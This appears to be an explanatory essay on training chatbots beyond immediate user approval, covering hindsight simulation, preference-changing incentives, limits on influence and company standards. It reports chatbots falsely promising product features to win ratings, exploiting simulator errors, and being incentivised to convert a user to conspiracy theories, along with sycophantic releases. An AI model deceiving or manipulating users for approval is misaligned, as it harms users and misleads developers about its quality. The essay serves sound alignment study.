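A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by promising a good result, because people usually rate its advice before they see the outcome. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several alternatives to immediate approval. Some would have people judge later, when they know more. Others would limit how far a system may change its users, or hold it to a standard other than what users say they want.

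### Rating after simulated consequences

Waiting for real consequences takes time, and letting people act on bad advice just to collect better ratings would be hard to justify. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). During training, a user talks to the chatbot and decides what to do. An AI model then predicts what would follow from that decision, and a rater sees the prediction before judging the chatbot. False promises no longer improve the chatbot's ratings, because the rater finds out that they were false.

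In the main test, a customer at an online shop needs a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which of three sets has it. The researchers score the outcome by what the customer needed. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set without the feature scores −1. Buying a suitable set scores the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid. If the suitable sets cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

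In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that a $1,010 set had 8K resolution, although the product data didn't specify its resolution. The customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, the cheapest one that did have 8K resolution.

An AI model played the customers and raters during training, but the researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person made one purchase decision and then rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

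| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing, but a developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

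The researchers had told participants what to want, so nobody could dispute what counted as a good purchase. The test also covered only ten shopping scenarios and used chatbots much weaker than today's. Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so their second ratings couldn't show whether a chatbot had wrongly told them no set was suitable.

Liang and colleagues checked whether their AI rater judged as people do. In ten scenarios, they asked 30 people which of two shops' chatbots they preferred, and the AI agreed with the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, though, perfect agreement would still happen about 5% of the time if the true rate of agreement were 74%.

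The researchers trained the model only on shopping, but training with hindsight also helped a little on other tasks. The average score on tests of whether a model makes things up rose from 0.44 to 0.50. A measure of sycophancy improved much less.

### When the simulation is wrong or stops too soon

The predictions don't have to be perfect. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, the average outcome score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 it had been with immediate ratings. They argue that errors in the simulation do less damage than errors in a user's expectations, because the chatbot can talk a user, but not the simulator, into expecting too much.

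A chatbot can also learn to exploit errors that were in the simulator from the start. Suppose the simulator overestimates how often extended warranties pay out. The chatbot can then make its advice look good in the simulated results by persuading customers to buy warranties, without deceiving the simulator. Developers can catch such an error by comparing predictions with what happened to real customers. That is much harder for advice about a quarrel between sisters, where the simulator has to predict how one would have reacted to an apology the other never made.

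Slow harms are a problem even for a perfect simulator, because every simulation has to stop somewhere. Suppose it covers N days, and each day counts γ times as much as the day before, where γ is slightly below 1. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the simulated comparison between two systems can be from the full one. As a share of the largest difference there could be, the limit is

γ^(N+1)

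If γ is 0.999, a day one year from now counts about 69% as much as today. In the worst case, the simulation then misses 97% of the largest possible difference if it covers a month, 69% if it covers a year, and 3% if it covers ten years. A television without the right feature disappoints its buyer as soon as she switches it on, so a short simulation is enough. But the office worker in the invented example, whose writing got worse, scored 11 in her first half-year with the assistant, compared with 10 without it. A six-month simulation would have made the assistant look like the better choice, although she ended up worse off with it.

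### When the system changes what people want

Hindsight corrects a user's expectations, but it doesn't help if the advice has changed the standard by which she judges the result. Most training methods ignore this possibility. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, they train a model on users' preferences as they were when the developer collected the data, even though users keep changing afterwards.

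Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put these changes into the mathematics. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. In theirs, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The system's action a can change both the state of the world s and the person:

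(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with probabilities that depend on a

The same action can therefore score well under one θ and badly under another, so the developer has to decide whose reward function counts.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob doesn't want to see them, and he rates each exposure at −100 and doing nothing at 0. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each exposure at +100.

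| Whose preferences count | Bob sees them once | Bob sees them three times | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 | −300 | Never show them |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them if there will be at least three occasions |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 300 | Always show them |

Judging the system by Bob's final preferences gives it an incentive to convert him even if it has only one chance. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback is closest to this, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Judging the system by Bob's preferences at each moment resembles how recommendation systems learn from clicks. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system judged by preferences at each moment will always have an incentive to change the person if it plans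 far enough ahead and the changed person is easier to satisfy.

Following Bob's initial preferences can also do harm, though they seem the safest choice here. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would have kept showing him conspiracy theories even if he later lost interest in them. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he became. Initial preferences also leave out everything people learn from using the system.

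Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to spend weeks winning Bob over, but it may show people clickbait because it doesn't take into account that they will later stop trusting its recommendations.

The numbers in Bob's case would be the same for a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones. Many parents would insist on the lessons, even though it may seem obvious that the system should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not show which preferences should count. The developer has to decide whether the change in preferences was good, or at least whether it came about in an acceptable way.

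They compared eight rules and found a flaw in each. The most cautious, which they call ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It resembles Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which also leaves conflicts between a person's judgments unresolved. ParetoUD protects Bob, but it also forbids the piano lessons, because the child's initial preferences count against them. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define once an assistant is part of someone's working day.

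Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A good teacher changes what her pupils want, and few complain later. But their parents, her colleagues and the school can usually see how she does it.

### Limits on how much a system may change people

If AI systems will influence people anyway, developers could try to keep that influence within limits. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints.

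| Constraint | What it requires | What a developer would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | How to measure the conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of a period, the person doesn't wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available | When the period ends |
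| Bounded influence | The person's preferences don't move too far or too fast, compared with a baseline | The baseline and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the person's preferences don't grow | What evidence settles the facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps her options open | Which options matter |

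The constraints can make up for each other's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, so Bob's conversion might pass, but epistemic integrity would rule the conversion out if the theories were false. The piano lessons could pass both constraints, which is an improvement on ParetoUD.

Whether a chatbot passes depends on the limit and the baseline, though. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots left people about 6 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship than relationship-avoiding ones did. If a developer used the relationship-avoiding chatbots as its baseline, the relationship-seeking ones would exceed a limit of 5 points a month but not a limit of 10. Kanwal and Tran don't say what the limit should be, but they suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For example, a developer might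 compare an educational system with a human tutor rather than with no teaching.

Bounded influence could also miss serious harm to a few people, because the formula compares average preferences. If 2 users in 100 moved by 50 points and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 1 point. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that gave harmful encouragement only to susceptible users, and those chatbots might pass such a test. A developer would need to look at the largest changes as well as the average.

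Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point and have not tested it. They admit that a no-intervention baseline fails people whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, who may need to change a lot. They also say that the requirements should depend on a system's influence. A tool that renames files doesn't need a model of its users' values, but a companion that someone talks to every evening might.

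### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

Two leading AI companies have published standards that go beyond immediate approval. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should not flatter users, or encourage them to use it or rely on it too much, when this isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it, but it should act differently if she has said that she wants to improve her programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

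According to the document, Claude should also care about users' long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of what is good for them, and should avoid moralizing because it is disrespectful. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it cares more about whether users leave ChatGPT "having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks. This goal is closer to users' interests than time spent, since a good answer can shorten a visit. But the company also counts return visits, which can reflect habit as well as usefulness.

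Outsiders could partly check whether Claude follows Anthropic's standard. They could send it pairs of requests for the same code, one of which mentions that the user wants to learn, and see whether it explains more in response to that request. This would test Claude's behavior, but not whether real users endorse their reliance on Claude.

To find that out, Anthropic would have to ask them, and their answers could depend on when and how it asked. The office worker who can no longer write reports may sincerely endorse relying on her assistant because she has forgotten what she could once do. Anthropic could ask new users which skills they want to keep, test those skills a year later, and show each user her results before asking whether she is happy with how much she relies on Claude. If someone had wanted to keep a skill, lost it and no longer minded, the company would know that her standard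 had changed, but not which of her two answers to follow.

OpenAI could ask people at the start of a visit what they want to do, and at the end whether they have done it. This would work well for some tasks. But the physics students studied by Krupp and colleagues often rated wrong answers as good, so people can leave wrongly believing they have done what they came to do. For code or bookings, the company could check the result itself. For someone who comes because he is lonely, it isn't clear what result to check.

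A case where the company's measures conflict would be a more revealing test. Suppose one version of ChatGPT helps more people finish their tasks and another brings more people back the next day. If OpenAI published both figures and said which version it released, outsiders could see which measure it puts first. When OpenAI chose to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it gave more weight to users' preferences and return visits than to its staff's doubts.

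Anthropic has promised to report how Claude's behavior differs from its intentions, for example in system cards. That is useful, but the company would be judging its own work by its own standard. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, recommend that Anthropic tie the undefined ethical terms in Claude's constitution to human rights law, which would give outsiders a standard the company didn't write. That standard would probably help more with questions like privacy and discrimination than with whether a user should still be able to write her own code.

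### What a good assistant would do

Another approach is to stop treating preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and often revise them. Asking what someone would want if she were better informed helps when she has changed her mind because she learned something, but not when her values have changed, since neither the old values nor the new ones have to rest on a mistake.

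They also think that much of the data developers call preferences records judgments of quality. A paid rater who compares two answers is usually judging how well each one follows the instructions, or how truthful or harmless it is, rather than which one she would want for herself. She can prefer a correct answer about tax law without having any interest in tax. On this view, training on human feedback already teaches a model standards for doing a job well, and developers should state those standards openly.

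For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that what she wanted in one setting applies in another. When she faces a hard choice between very different options, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It leaves room for her values to change but doesn't manipulate them, and it considers other people's interests. It may refuse to help her hurt someone, even if she would strongly approve of the help.

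We judge many human jobs by professional standards, even when clients are happy. An accountant who gets tax returns wrong is a bad accountant even if her clients love her. The mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues gives some support for judging AI this way, since the chatbot that followed teachers' advice avoided the loss of learning. A teacher's standards apply even to pupils who would rather just have the answer, and exam scores can show whether following those standards worked.

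But the standard depends on the role, and an AI system's role isn't always settled. A good tutor withholds some answers, which would be infuriating in a secretary. Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's manner can move people toward seeing it as a friend, so developers can influence which standard users apply. People also agree much less about what makes a good AI companion than about what makes a good accountant.

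Preferences are still good enough for many purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the examples of grocery shopping and travel planning, where people usually know how to weigh one thing against another. If a traveler prefers the slow train because it is cheaper, an assistant can book it without a theory of her values.

### Who decides which approval counts

All of these proposals face the same objection, that they let someone other than the user decide which of her judgments to trust. In the television test, the researchers decided what a good purchase was. In the other proposals, a developer would choose how long a simulation runs, which version of Bob to listen to, how much influence is too much, or what a good assistant does. Developers also have commercial interests, and may find it convenient to decide that users who complain are confused and satisfied users are well informed. Some of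 the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o would say this had already happened to them.

One reply to this objection is that a developer who uses immediate approval also chooses which judgments count. It asks people just after the answer, before the results are known, and counts only those who press a button. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that training methods in general favor a person's preferences at one time over those at another, whether or not anyone intended it. This reply weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because a developer that can't avoid some influence over which judgments count could still exert more than it needs to.

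A developer takes more power when it corrects users' judgments about ends rather than means. Telling a customer that her television lacks 8K resolution corrects a judgment about means, and she can still say she doesn't mind. Bernheim would accept this, as long as the developer doesn't choose the facts to get the answer it wants. Deciding that a lonely man is wrong to value his chatbot overrules his judgment about ends and needs a much stronger justification. Giving users hindsight is therefore easier to defend than limiting how far their values may change.

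Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. They warn that a single powerful AI built to serve humanity's combined preferences would probably end in "a tyranny of creator values". Negotiation would reduce the developer's power, but it might not give individual users more. If a user wants a warm, flattering chatbot and can't have one, it may matter little to her whether the company or a panel of citizens made that decision.

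Developers can also separate what they train a model to do from what they allow users to choose. For example, a company could train its standard model on ratings given with hindsight and still let users choose a warmer or more agreeable one. That way, nobody would lose an option because the company distrusted their approval. This wouldn't protect people who choose a flattering model because they mistake its flattery for honesty, but the company could tell them how often each version agrees with users who are wrong.

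Users could make some of these decisions themselves. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A developer who always followed the first request, or always the second, would be choosing for her. The developer could instead ask Alice, when she makes the first request, how hard it should be to cancel. She might choose a day's delay, a reminder of her reasons, or no obstacle. But the developer would still have to choose a default for users who don't answer, and many of them would probably never change it.
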